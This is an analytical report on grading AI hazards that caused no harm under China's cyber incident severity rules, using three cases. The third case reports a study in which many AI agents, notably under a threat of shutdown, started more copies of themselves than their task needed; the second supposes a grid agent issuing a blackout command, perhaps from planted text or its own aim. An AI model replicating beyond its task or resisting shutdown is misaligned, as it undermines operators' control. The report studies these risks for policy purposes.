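# Grading AI hazards that have not yet caused harm under China's cyber incident severity scheme

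## What is an incident grade, and what is a hazard?

Chinese emergency management sorts emergencies into four grades of severity: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. The same grades apply to floods, factory explosions, epidemics and cyberattacks, and failures of artificial intelligence (AI) are now graded as cyber incidents. Officials grade a cyber incident mostly by the harm it has already done, judged by how much business it interrupted, how important the affected system was and how far society suffered. That works for a data breach or an outage. It is much less clear how to grade a known danger that has not hurt anyone, such as a model that may be able to help build a weapon, and the answer depends partly on what the grade is for.

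### What a grade decides

The Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, is the basis of the system. It covers sudden events that cause, or may cause, serious harm to society and that call for emergency measures. It divides the work into four phases. Prevention and preparedness means registering sources of danger, writing plans and stocking supplies. Monitoring and warning means watching for signs of trouble and alerting people before it arrives. Response and rescue begins once the event has happened, and recovery and reconstruction covers repairs, compensation and the inquiry into causes. The law grades natural disasters, accidents and public health events by the degree of social harm, the extent of the impact and "other factors". It leaves the detailed criteria to the State Council (China's cabinet) or a department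 the Council chooses.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, makes those criteria the basis for reporting an event and for handling it at the right level. An event's grade therefore determines who is told about it, how quickly, and who takes command.

For cyber incidents the speed comes from a separate instrument, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Reporting Measures), in force since 1 November 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with an appendix of numerical thresholds for each grade. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, shows that a network operator must check every incident against that appendix and must report only those in the top three grades. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025),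 a reprint of the CAC's answers to journalists, sets out which reports must then travel on to Beijing. For an ordinary company the result looks like this:

| Grade | Who ordinarily directs the response | How far the report must go |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major (特别重大) | The province, with the central leadership deciding the overall response | Provincial cyberspace office within 4 hours; national CAC within 1 hour more |
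| Major (重大) | The province | Provincial cyberspace office within 4 hours; national CAC within 1 hour more |
| Relatively major (较大) | The city | Provincial cyberspace office within 4 hours |
| General (一般) | The county | No duty to report under the Measures |

The clocks run faster where the incident touches critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as those behind power or finance. The operator then has one hour to tell the police and the department that protects its sector, and for the top two grades that department has half an hour to tell the national authorities. Central government bodies get two hours, then one. (Translations of the grades vary, and this can trip a reader up: China Law Library calls the top three "significantly critical", "critical" and "major", so its "major" is the grade called relatively major here.)

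A difference of one grade therefore matters a lot in practice. News of a major incident at an ordinary company should reach the national regulator within five hours of the company learning of it, while a general incident need not be reported outside the company.

China's emergency system has two other four-step scales besides the grades. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025), an explainer from the state broadcaster, separates the alerts that officials issue before an event from the response levels they activate after it. The alerts run from blue up to red, and officials choose the colour by how urgent the threat is, how it is developing and how much harm it might do. For example, officials give a typhoon a colour while it is still out at sea, then grade it and pick a matching response level once it has come ashore and wrecked a town. The wider system therefore covers danger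 that has not yet become harm, at least for the kinds of event that officials know how to forecast. The 2025 plan also requires anyone responsible for reporting an event that may grow into a major or particularly major one to report it at once, whatever its current grade.

The plan mentions AI in its monitoring chapter, under which authorities are to watch for early signs of trouble in many areas, including earthquakes, infectious disease, food safety, network data security and "artificial intelligence security". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that Beijing is seriously considering AI catastrophes, and they write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The second claim goes slightly further than the plan, which lists AI security as something to monitor but not as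 a type of event. The event types do include cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, all under accidents. Because AI emergencies have no category of their own, in practice they fall under the cyber scheme. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, also used the cyber scheme in its September 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI, which borrows its incident categories from the cyber standard and follows the four phases of the law.

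The Emergency Response Law covers events that "may cause" serious harm. The Reporting Measures leave out potential harm and define a cybersecurity incident as an event that has harmed networks, systems or data and has had a bad effect on the state, society or the economy.

### Hazards, near-misses and risk

A hazard is a "potential source of harm". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, takes this definition from established engineering practice. A leaking petrol tank is a hazard even if the petrol never catches fire.

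*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applied the distinction to AI for the OECD, the intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies. It defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such an incident. The paper also defines a serious AI hazard, where the plausible outcome is something such as death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure. This ranks hazards crudely, and only by how bad the outcome would be, because the definitions require the outcome to be plausible but don't grade how plausible it is. The term "hazard" covers not only AI models in general but also elements of a system's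 design, its training and the setting in which it operates.

A near-miss is an event that would have caused harm if a safeguard or chance had not stopped it. A barrier is any safeguard that stands between a hazard and harm, such as a line of code, a locked door or a human reviewer. Perset and Aranda count near-misses as hazards, which seems right. Near-misses are easier to work with than most hazards because they have a date, a place and usually a log.

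A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can, or may be able to, help cause serious harm. Its only date is that of the test, and nothing need have happened outside the laboratory. Many findings support only the weaker claim that a model may be able to help, because testers often cannot tell how much its answers would help a determined person.

Latent misalignment, which is harder to define, is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users when that tendency has not yet led to a harmful act. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the danger into a misaligned motive, a capability that would let the model act on it, and an ability to evade monitoring while doing so. The motives it tests for include self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI systems and the more mundane motive of sycophancy.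 Separating the parts is useful because a model can have one without the others. A capable model with no such motive is dangerous mainly when someone misuses it, while a model with the motive but little skill may be only a nuisance.

A grading scheme should count misalignment as a hazard on its own, even before anyone has shown that the model could do much damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers have long accepted that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, yet the literature on AI alignment concentrates on the catastrophic version, in which the system is superintelligent and scheming. The broader engineering usage suits a grading scheme better, because a scheme with four levels needs to cover less severe hazards too.

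Regulators choose how close a danger must come to causing harm before anyone has to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review that draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists this "level of risk materialization" as one of seven such choices. The others include who reports, to whom, and whether the law requires them to.

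Once harm is no longer required, severity is not enough. Severity is how bad the outcome is or would be; likelihood is how probable it is; risk combines the two. Perset and Aranda use the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a densely populated area. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = likelihood × severity

This formula treats a 1 percent chance of cutting off a million people the same as a certainty of cutting off 10,000, because the expected number is 10,000 in both cases. Few governments would treat them alike, which is one reason real schemes tend to be more complicated than multiplying two numbers.

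Consequence-based grading avoids this problem because it sets the grade by harm that has already occurred, so only the damage has to be measured. Forward-looking grading sets the grade by the harm that could follow and how likely it is, so both must be estimated. For some AI hazards, these estimates are very poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, and reports that experts disagree widely about it. Multiplying an extreme severity by an unknown likelihood could give almost any result.

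### Three cases

Three cases will make the differences concrete. In all of them the harm done is nil.

Case A is a tentative finding of dangerous capability. In May 2025 the American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had placed on any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim as making the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal. The company was concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its frontier safety policy, a set of advance commitments tied to what a model can do, requires the stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

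Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them anyway, partly to get practice with them before they became necessary, and said that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed the model to be below the threshold. The measures included classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for weapons-related material in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic did not apply the heavier protections to every model. It released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower standard, according to the system card for the pair. Applying the Chinese rules to this case requires assuming that the developer runs its service in China, because the Reporting Measures bind only operators that do.

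Case B is hypothetical. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools as well as producing text, works in the control system of an electricity grid. It issues a command that would cut power to 12 million people. A permission check compares the command with the list of actions the agent is allowed to take and blocks it, so the power stays on.

We assume that the command was valid and would have taken effect, so we know almost exactly how much harm was averted. This is rare for AI hazards and is the main reason for inventing the case. We do not specify the cause. The agent may have misread an instruction, an attacker may have planted text for it to find, or it may have been pursuing an aim of its own. We also leave open whether a later barrier would have caught the command if the permission check had failed.

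Case C is the nearest of the three to latent misalignment. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to see whether they would copy themselves unasked. Each model ran as an agent on a Kubernetes cluster, a common way to run many copies of a service across several machines, and completed ten trials in each of two scenarios. In one, traffic surged and the agent had to bring its own service back to a healthy load. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions never mentioned replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's earlier account of the work, emphasizes that the agent had to notice the pressure and form the intention on its own.

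The researchers counted how often each agent made more copies than the task required. They combined this overuse rate with the total number of copies and the rate of successful replication into a risk score, which is high only when a model both replicates successfully and makes more copies than needed. More than half of the models showed what they call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

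The ability to replicate poorly predicted the tendency to make too many copies. In the traffic scenario, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but the Qwen model made too many copies in all ten and the Claude model in none. Under the threat of shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten and the Qwen model in none. Testing only one of these scenarios would have missed the excessive replication by one of the models.

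No copy got out, because the experiments ran in an isolated cloud environment. The trials also measured something narrower than the paper's headline suggests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues define self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and running environment onto other machines without human supervision, but the trials mostly recorded an agent starting extra copies of a service on a cluster it already had the tools to manage. The proprietary models' weights were never on the cluster, since the researchers reached those models through their vendors' interfaces. And an agent that starts more copies than it needs after being told to keep a service running may be overzealous rather than disobedient. The study is decent evidence that many models start too many copies under pressure, and that this tendency can stay hidden until the pressure changes, but it is much weaker evidence that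 any of them would try to escape.

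## How do Chinese rules grade a cyber incident?

Two documents determine the grade of a cyber incident. The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023), the recommended national standard for sorting and grading incidents (the grading standard), supplies the method. The appendix to the Reporting Measures (the Grading Guide) sets numerical thresholds for applying it. An operator that finds something wrong has to decide whether it is an incident, look up the grade, and then report by a deadline that depends on what kind of organisation the operator is.

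### What counts as an incident

Article 12 of the Reporting Measures defines an incident, and clause 3.4 of the grading standard uses almost the same words. Both require damage to networks, systems or data as well as a harmful effect on the outside world, and both the damage and the effect must already have happened. A flood that destroys a company's server room is an incident if customers lose service, but arguably not if it affects nobody outside the building.

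Article 12 also lists causes: human action, attacks, vulnerabilities and latent hazards in the network, defects or failures in hardware and software, and force majeure. The list is open-ended, so it excludes very little. If an AI agent wiped a customer database because it made a poor decision, the event would qualify even without an attacker or an ordinary software bug.

The requirement of harm excludes far more. Vulnerabilities and latent hazards (漏洞隐患, translated as "vulnerabilities or hidden dangers" in the law firm Zhong Lun's guide, *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*) appear only among the causes of an incident. A flaw therefore counts as part of an incident only once it has led to harm. The grading standard does have a category of incident for latent hazards, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition of an incident.

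### Importance, business loss and social harm

The grading standard grades an incident on three factors: the importance of whatever the incident hit, which the standard calls the affected object; business loss, which is the damage to the organisation whose systems failed; and social harm, which is the damage to everybody else.

*GB/Z 20986-2007*, the guideline that the standard replaced, has the same factors under older names and shows how they fit together. It sorts systems into particularly important, important and general ones. It sorts losses into four levels according to what it costs to get the system running again and undo the damage, and at the top level the cost is more than the organisation can bear. Importance and loss together give a grade:

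| Importance of the system | Particularly severe loss | Severe loss | Relatively large loss | Relatively small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly important | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major | General |
| Important | Major | Relatively major | General | General |
| General | Relatively major | General | General | General |

Each step down in a system's importance lowers the incident's grade by one until it reaches the lowest grade. A severe loss is a major incident at a particularly important system and a general incident at an ordinary firm's system.

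The 2007 guideline assesses social harm separately, on four levels set largely by how far the harm spreads, from most of a province at the top to part of a single city at the bottom. Each level corresponds to a grade, and the incident takes either that grade or the one from the other criteria, whichever is higher.

The whole method fits into one line. Number the levels upwards from 1, so that importance (I) runs from 1 to 3 while loss (L) and social harm (S) run from 1 to 4, and let a grade of 4 mean particularly major. Then:

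grade = max(1, I + L − 3, S)

The formula adds the importance of the affected system to the size of the loss, then grades the incident by either that total or the social harm, whichever is higher. A small loss at a vital system therefore can't score highly unless the public suffers too. The lowest level of loss is "relatively small", so the formula has no level for an incident that caused no loss.

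The 2023 revision kept the three factors and three levels of importance. The grading standard's foreword records new wording for the method and for the four grades, plus a new step-by-step grading procedure, but no fourth factor, so the 2007 table is probably still a fair guide to the logic. The foreword also records some changes of substance:

- The document went from a technical guideline to a recommended national standard, which carries more authority but still does not bind anyone by itself.
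- "Information system" became "affected object", a wider term that fits a dataset or an online service as well as a machine room.
- "System loss" became "business loss", so the measure moved from broken equipment towards interrupted work.
- "Social impact" became "social harm".
- Seven categories of incident became ten. The additions are improper operation (such as abuse of access rights), latent hazards and abnormal behaviour. New subtypes include ransomware, attacks through suppliers, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a system relies on.

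The change from "impact" to "harm" makes the rules harder to apply to hazards. News that a widely used model can help design a pathogen would certainly have an impact on society and might well cause alarm, but it is much less clear that the news would amount to social harm.

### Where the importance rating comes from

The grading standard lists only two documents needed to apply it: a glossary and GB/T 22240-2020, the rating guide for China's multi-level protection scheme. The rating guide is most obviously useful for assessing the importance factor.

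According to DigiChina's *Translation*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the scheme ranks networks by their sensitivity and by the potential harm to national security if someone penetrates or damages them. Higher-ranked networks must meet stricter security requirements.

The scheme's general rules, the *信息安全等级保护管理办法*, set five levels. At level one, damage to the system would hurt the lawful interests of particular people or organisations and go no further. At level two it would hurt those interests seriously, or do some harm to social order or the public interest. Level three is for systems whose failure would seriously harm social order or would touch national security, and levels four and five are for progressively worse harm of that kind. The power industry has its own version, the *电力行业网络安全等级保护管理办法* (2022), which asks how bad things would be if a network were destroyed,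 stopped working, or had its data altered, leaked or lost. (It does not cover nuclear safety or networks that handle state secrets.)

Each of these levels is based on harm that has not happened. An official or operator estimates what would follow if the system were broken and assigns a level, often years before any incident. When an incident does occur, that earlier estimate helps determine its grade. China's consequence-based grading therefore already includes a forward-looking judgement, and nobody seems to consider it too speculative to use.

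Under the protection scheme, though, this judgement covers only the harm that would follow if the system failed or somebody attacked it. That suits a power grid or a payments network, which is dangerous mainly when it stops, but a capable AI model may be dangerous when it is working perfectly. If Claude Opus 4 had gone offline for a week in May 2025, its users would have been annoyed and some businesses would have lost money, and a protection rating would take that into account. It would not cover what worried Anthropic in Case A, which was the model running normally and answering a question about nerve agents.

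The scheme's general rules tell operators to rate their own systems, but many companies in China have not put the scheme into practice, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a briefing from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Those companies have no official rating to use for the importance factor, so someone has to improvise one during the incident.

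### The thresholds

A company with four hours to report an incident would struggle to debate degrees of importance. The Grading Guide makes grading easier by providing what the CAC describes as a limited list of examples.

Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the Guide in full. Each of the top three grades begins with three broad descriptions: severe damage to important systems, a loss of data that threatens national security and social stability, and anything else of comparable gravity. A list of more specific conditions follows, and meeting any one of them is generally enough. These are the main numbers:

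| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose utilities, transport, medical care or other daily needs suffer | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share of the population whose daily life suffers | 30% of a city-level area | 50% of a city-level area | 50% of a province |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
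| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Important government or news websites go down | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million | RMB 20 million | RMB 100 million |

An incident that exactly meets a threshold counts as having reached it. The websites covered also change with the grade, from city-level sites in the lower two columns to provincial and central sites in the last. An incident that falls below the first column but still poses some threat or has some effect is a general incident. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) puts the three monetary thresholds at about $700,000, $2.8 million and $14 million, which are fairly low for a large technology company.

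Published versions of the Guide disagree about two of these rows. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million people as the threshold for both major and particularly major incidents, so the measure would not distinguish the two grades. That figure is almost certainly a mistake. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) and the Chinese-language 2023 draft of the Guide both give 1 million for a major incident. At the other two grades, the threshold for people with leaked records is ten times the threshold for people without power or water, and only the 1 million figure keeps that ratio.

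The sources also disagree about how long critical infrastructure has to be down before an incident is graded relatively major. Morgan Lewis, Yang and Mayer Brown all give 10 minutes for a complete stoppage and 30 minutes for a stoppage of the main functions. JETRO gives 30 minutes and two hours, as does Zhang (2025) in *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The longer times match the 2023 draft, so JETRO and Zhang probably carried over figures that the CAC later changed. An operator in doubt would be wise to use the shorter times.

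The CAC made the final rules stricter than the draft on critical infrastructure, cutting the stoppage that counts as a major incident from two hours to one. It loosened the thresholds for disruption to a local population, raising the share that must be affected from 10 to 30 percent of a city-level area for a relatively major incident, and from 30 to 50 percent of a province for a particularly major one. It also added medical care and shopping to the list of daily needs, which had covered only utilities and transport.

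The thresholds imply a value for each person's records that, oddly, falls as the grade rises. A leak of 1 million people's records counts the same as a loss of RMB 5 million, or 5 yuan per person. At the next grade, 10 million people match RMB 20 million, or 2 yuan each, and at the top grade, 100 million people match RMB 100 million, or 1 yuan each. The CAC probably didn't mean these figures as a valuation of privacy. The drafters seem to have picked round numbers that rise tenfold from grade to grade for people but only four or five times for money.

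The Guide also has a test, separate from the table, for the spread of illegal and harmful information. Under this test, 1,000 reposts or 10,000 views can make an incident relatively major, and 100,000 reposts or a million views can make it particularly major. The test applies when someone attacks and tampers with a website or platform, so a chatbot that produces the same material without any attack does not obviously meet it.

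The scheme has no numerical threshold for deaths or injuries. If a model gave someone instructions for making a poison and twenty people died, the operator would have to rely on the broad final condition, which covers other incidents that seriously threaten or affect national security, social order, economic development or the public interest.

That final condition is the most flexible part of the Guide and the hardest to interpret. In Morgan Lewis' translation, it covers incidents that pose a threat or cause an impact, while Zhang's version requires both a threat and a significant negative impact. The Chinese text of the 2023 draft joins the two phrases with a mark that works like the comma in a list, so it doesn't show which reading is correct. If the condition means "or", a grave threat could receive a high grade before its worst effects occurred, but the event would first have to meet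 Article 12's definition of an incident.

It is similarly unclear how the Guide grades data leaks. Mayer Brown reads it as making any leak of "important data" at least relatively major, and any leak of "core data" at least major. Both are legal classes of data that bear on national security or the public interest, and core data is the more sensitive. The translated conditions are a little narrower, covering leaks that pose a serious threat to national security and social stability. Mayer Brown's reading is safer for a company to follow, because few regulators would accept that core data had leaked harmlessly.

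### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company runs a popular chatbot and a thief copies the account details of 12 million users. The company spends RMB 3 million on investigators, repairs and compensation. Nobody loses electricity, and the service stays up.

The incident is major by number of personal records, because 12 million lies between the thresholds of 10 million and 100 million. It is only general by cost, because RMB 3 million is below the lowest threshold of RMB 5 million. Meeting one condition is enough for a grade, so the company has a major incident despite its low cost.

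In symbols, the Guide takes the highest grade that any single measure produces:

grade = max(people affected, records, outage, direct loss, …)

The scheme never adds the measures together. If the company had a second week in which it leaked 9 million people's records, lost RMB 19 million and knocked out heating for 900,000 people, each figure would fall just short of the major threshold. On the numbers alone, the incident would be relatively major, one grade lower. Most people would think this week considerably worse than the first, and an official who agreed could use the broad final condition to raise the grade.

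Taking the maximum makes reporting faster, because the company can report as soon as it knows that 10 million records have leaked, without waiting for its financial losses to be calculated. The drawback is that results can be strange near the boundaries, where one more leaked record can bring in the national regulator.

### Who reports, and how fast

The operator makes the first judgement itself. Yang reproduces the official report form, which asks for an initial grade and the criteria behind it. The version in JETRO's briefing tells the operator to cite the relevant conditions of the Guide. Then the deadlines apply, here with the recipient of each report:

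| Where the incident happens | First report | Deadline | Onward report if major or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | National CAC and Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
| Central party or state body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | National CAC, within 1 hour |
| Any other operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | National CAC, within 1 hour |

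These figures come from the CAC's answers, which say that the deadlines for passing a report on apply to the department that first receives it. JETRO's table presents them as deadlines for operators, which would give a power company half an hour to report a serious incident. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025), another law firm's summary, adds that the operator's deadline runs from when it discovers or becomes aware of the incident. If a thief spent a month inside the chatbot company's network before the company noticed, that month would not count toward its deadline.

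Ordinary operators have four hours to report an incident, up from one hour in the 2023 draft. Few companies will understand a break-in by then, so the Measures at first require only who and what the incident affected, when and where it happened, its type and grade, the harm so far, and the steps taken in response. Operators can report the likely course of events, the causes and any clues to the attacker later.

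The commentaries also differ on how soon supplementary information must follow the first report. China Law Library gives 24 hours, but Zhang explains that this limit was in the draft and that the final text requires only a timely supplement. The official form gives 72 hours after the first report, which can serve as a working deadline. A full account of causes, harm, responsibility and lessons is due within 30 days after the response ends.

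The follow-up report includes "possible further impact and harm", so the authorities collect a forecast for every serious incident. This forecast can help them decide what to do next, but the Guide gives no method for turning it into a grade.

The exemption for general incidents is slightly unclear. Zhong Lun and JETRO treat it as settled, but Yang notes that the Measures never state it explicitly, although the official reporting website offered only the top three grades. The form that JETRO reproduces from the CAC's channel on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, also has boxes for "general" and "other". An operator can therefore apparently report a lesser incident even if it doesn't have to.

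Operators have good reason not to grade an incident too low. Late, false or missing reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties for both the company and the responsible managers. According to JETRO's briefing, the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to RMB 10 million for a company and RMB 1 million for an individual where the consequences for cybersecurity are serious. Yang also cites the Personal Information Protection Law, under which fines can reach RMB 50 million or 5 percent of annual revenue.

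An operator may be treated leniently if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reported on time and reduced the harm. Zhang notes that the draft would have rewarded an operator for making its best efforts to reduce the harm, while the final text requires it to have reduced the harm effectively.

Most companies will seldom reach these thresholds. JETRO judges that Japanese firms in China are unlikely to have a reportable incident because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. A leading AI developer whose chatbot has tens of millions of users could reach the thresholds with one bad leak. Its exposure comes from the size of its user base and has little to do with how capable or dangerous its models are, so a small laboratory with a very dangerous model and few customers would be unlikely to reach the thresholds.

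### The guide for generative AI

Generative AI has its own document, TC260's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025; "the AI emergency guide"). TC260 consulted on a draft for just under two weeks in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). The final version is a practice guide, which helps companies follow the rules but adds no legal duties.

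The guide applies the same three factors as the grading standard. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) describes a ranking by the importance of the affected AI services and data and by the seriousness of business losses. The third factor is social harm.

Summaries of the guide differ on how many kinds of incident it recognises. MLex counts ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues also count ten. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes three types. The formal list more likely has ten, because the grading standard has ten categories and MLex's examples correspond to three of them. The three types may be a looser grouping of the same material. The count does not affect the grade, which depends on the factors regardless of category.

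LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes that the guide considers causes, threats and attack methods as well as harms, and sets out management measures and technical methods for the response. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) names AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks on AI services as two of the risks it covers.

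These two risks fit the three factors very differently. A cyberattack on an AI service resembles any other cyberattack: the service has some importance, the attack interrupts business, and the public may suffer as a result. But an AI service can spread misinformation while its servers keep running and its customers keep paying. Business loss is then close to zero, however important the service is. The grade depends almost entirely on social harm, the only factor that measures what the service does to other people rather than what happens to the service. The same would be true of a model that helped a criminal or acted against its users' wishes while otherwise working normally.

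The approach may spread beyond China. In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and others submitted the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026) to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The text is a draft international guideline on managing security incidents in generative AI services.

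## What grade does a discovery get when nobody has been harmed?

None of the three cases gets a grade. The possible weapons skills of Claude Opus 4, the blocked command to the power grid and the agents that made too many copies all fall outside the definition of an incident, so operators don't have to report them. If an official graded them anyway, each would be rated "general", and operators don't have to report general incidents either.

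### The three cases under the scheme

In Case A, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed Anthropic's stronger protections against misuse for weapons. (The analysis again assumes a developer that runs its service in China.) That uncertainty damaged no network, system or data and had no bad effect on society. Article 12 requires both kinds of harm, so the case meets neither requirement.

An official who went on to assess the three factors might rate the service's importance fairly high, since many people and businesses use it. There was no business loss, because the service ran normally. The extra safeguards almost certainly cost more than RMB 5 million, the threshold for a relatively major incident, but that threshold covers direct losses from an incident, and in the Opus 4 case there was no damage to repair. Counting precautions as losses would also give careful developers worse grades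 than careless ones, which can't be what the CAC wants. There was no social harm either.

When business loss and social harm are both zero, a system's importance can't raise the grade by itself. In the formula drawn from the 2007 table, even a system of the highest importance (3) with the lowest level of loss (1) scores 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, a general incident.

Case B is more uncomfortable. Because the permission check blocked the agent's command, the grid operator doesn't have to tell anyone, even though the system's importance is as high as the scheme allows. If the command had gone through, 12 million people would have lost power, which is above the 10 million threshold for a particularly major incident. The Guide sets no minimum duration for that threshold, so even a short blackout would have counted, and the national authorities would have had to be told within 90 minutes.

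Case C scores lowest on every measure. It happened on an isolated test cluster, and the extra copies used only computing time that the researchers had set aside for the purpose. The same behaviour on a live service could well be an incident. For example, an agent that filled a hospital's servers with copies of itself until the appointment system stopped would have harmed both a network and the public.

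| | Case A: possible weapons skills | Case B: blocked grid command | Case C: excessive copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the system | Perhaps fairly high | Highest | Low |
| Business loss | None | None | None |
| Social harm | None | None | None |
| Grade under the present rules | None | None | None |
| Grade if an official waived the definition | General | General | General |
| Grade if the harm had followed | Left to the broad final condition | Particularly major | Depends on what the copies disrupted |

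By comparison, a city government's website going down for two hours is a relatively major incident in Morgan Lewis' translation of the Guide. The cause can be an attack or a plain failure, so a disk that breaks overnight is enough. The city must report it and later explain the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it learned.

The grid operator in Case B doesn't have to produce any such account, although it is far more important to know why its agent issued the command. An agent that misread an instruction needs a different remedy from one that followed text planted by an attacker.

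An operator can still report voluntarily. The official form in JETRO's briefing has a box for latent security risks under incident type. However, the form has a compulsory field for harm already done, including the number of people affected and the economic loss, so the grid operator would have to enter zeros. A later field, not marked as compulsory, is for how the situation may develop and what harm may follow. In JETRO's version, the instruction in that field is to describe the harm already done, which is probably a copying mistake.

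### How far the word "threat" reaches

All this is arguably too strict. In Morgan Lewis' translation, the Guide's broad final conditions cover incidents that "pose a threat" as well as those that have an effect, and a threat normally hasn't happened yet. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) says the grades depend partly on the level of "potential adverse impact". On that reading, a blocked command that would have cut off 12 million people could be graded particularly major, and so could a model that may help someone make a nerve agent.

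Each of these conditions applies to "cybersecurity incidents" that pose a threat, but Article 12 defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that has done harm. An official has to decide whether there was an incident before grading its severity, and the threat wording affects only the grade. Clifford Chance also treats adverse impact as part of the definition and potential impact as a matter for the grade. According to *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, a commentary by another law firm, CMS, an event is an incident only if it causes damage.

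The wording still matters, most obviously for stolen data. Copying core data harms the data immediately, but the harm to national security usually comes later, when somebody uses the copy. The Guide grades the theft by how serious that later danger is.

The same could apply to a model's weights, if regulators accepted that weights were important data. If thieves stole the weights of the model in Case A, the theft would be an incident, and the model's possible skill with weapons could raise it to the highest grade, even though that skill would not have counted toward a grade before the theft.

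Other Chinese data rules work similarly. Under *数据安全事件分级*, the grading annex for data incidents at banks and insurers, an incident can be major because it may interrupt business across a region, but only once data has been leaked, damaged or misused. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, also includes harm in its definition of an incident. The CAC therefore probably left hazards out deliberately.

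The translators' disagreement over "or" and "and" matters little here because the argument from "threat" fails under both readings, immediately with "and" and at Article 12 with "or".

Chinese drafters explicitly include potential harm when they want a rule to cover it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2017 measures on internet security threats (*公共互联网网络安全威胁监测与处置办法*) define a threat to include security hazards and malicious programs that may harm the public or already have. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify the authorities when a leak has occurred or may occur. Article 12 has no such wording. This is an argument from silence, and the 2017 measures come from a different ministry, so it deserves only moderate weight.

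The statutes behind the Reporting Measures are better evidence. Both require companies to fix hazards, and attach the duty to report to incidents. JETRO quotes Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which requires operators to deal promptly with risks such as system vulnerabilities and to report events that actually endanger cybersecurity. Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, a company that finds a defect must remedy it at once, and a company that has an incident must remedy it, tell users and report it.

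The forecast that Article 7 of the Reporting Measures requires adds little to the argument from "threat", because officials want forecasts only of how existing harm might grow. In Zhong Lun's translation, the forecast covers "potential further impact and harm", and "further" implies that some harm has already occurred. CAC officials also told journalists that prompt reporting after an incident helps stop the harm from spreading.

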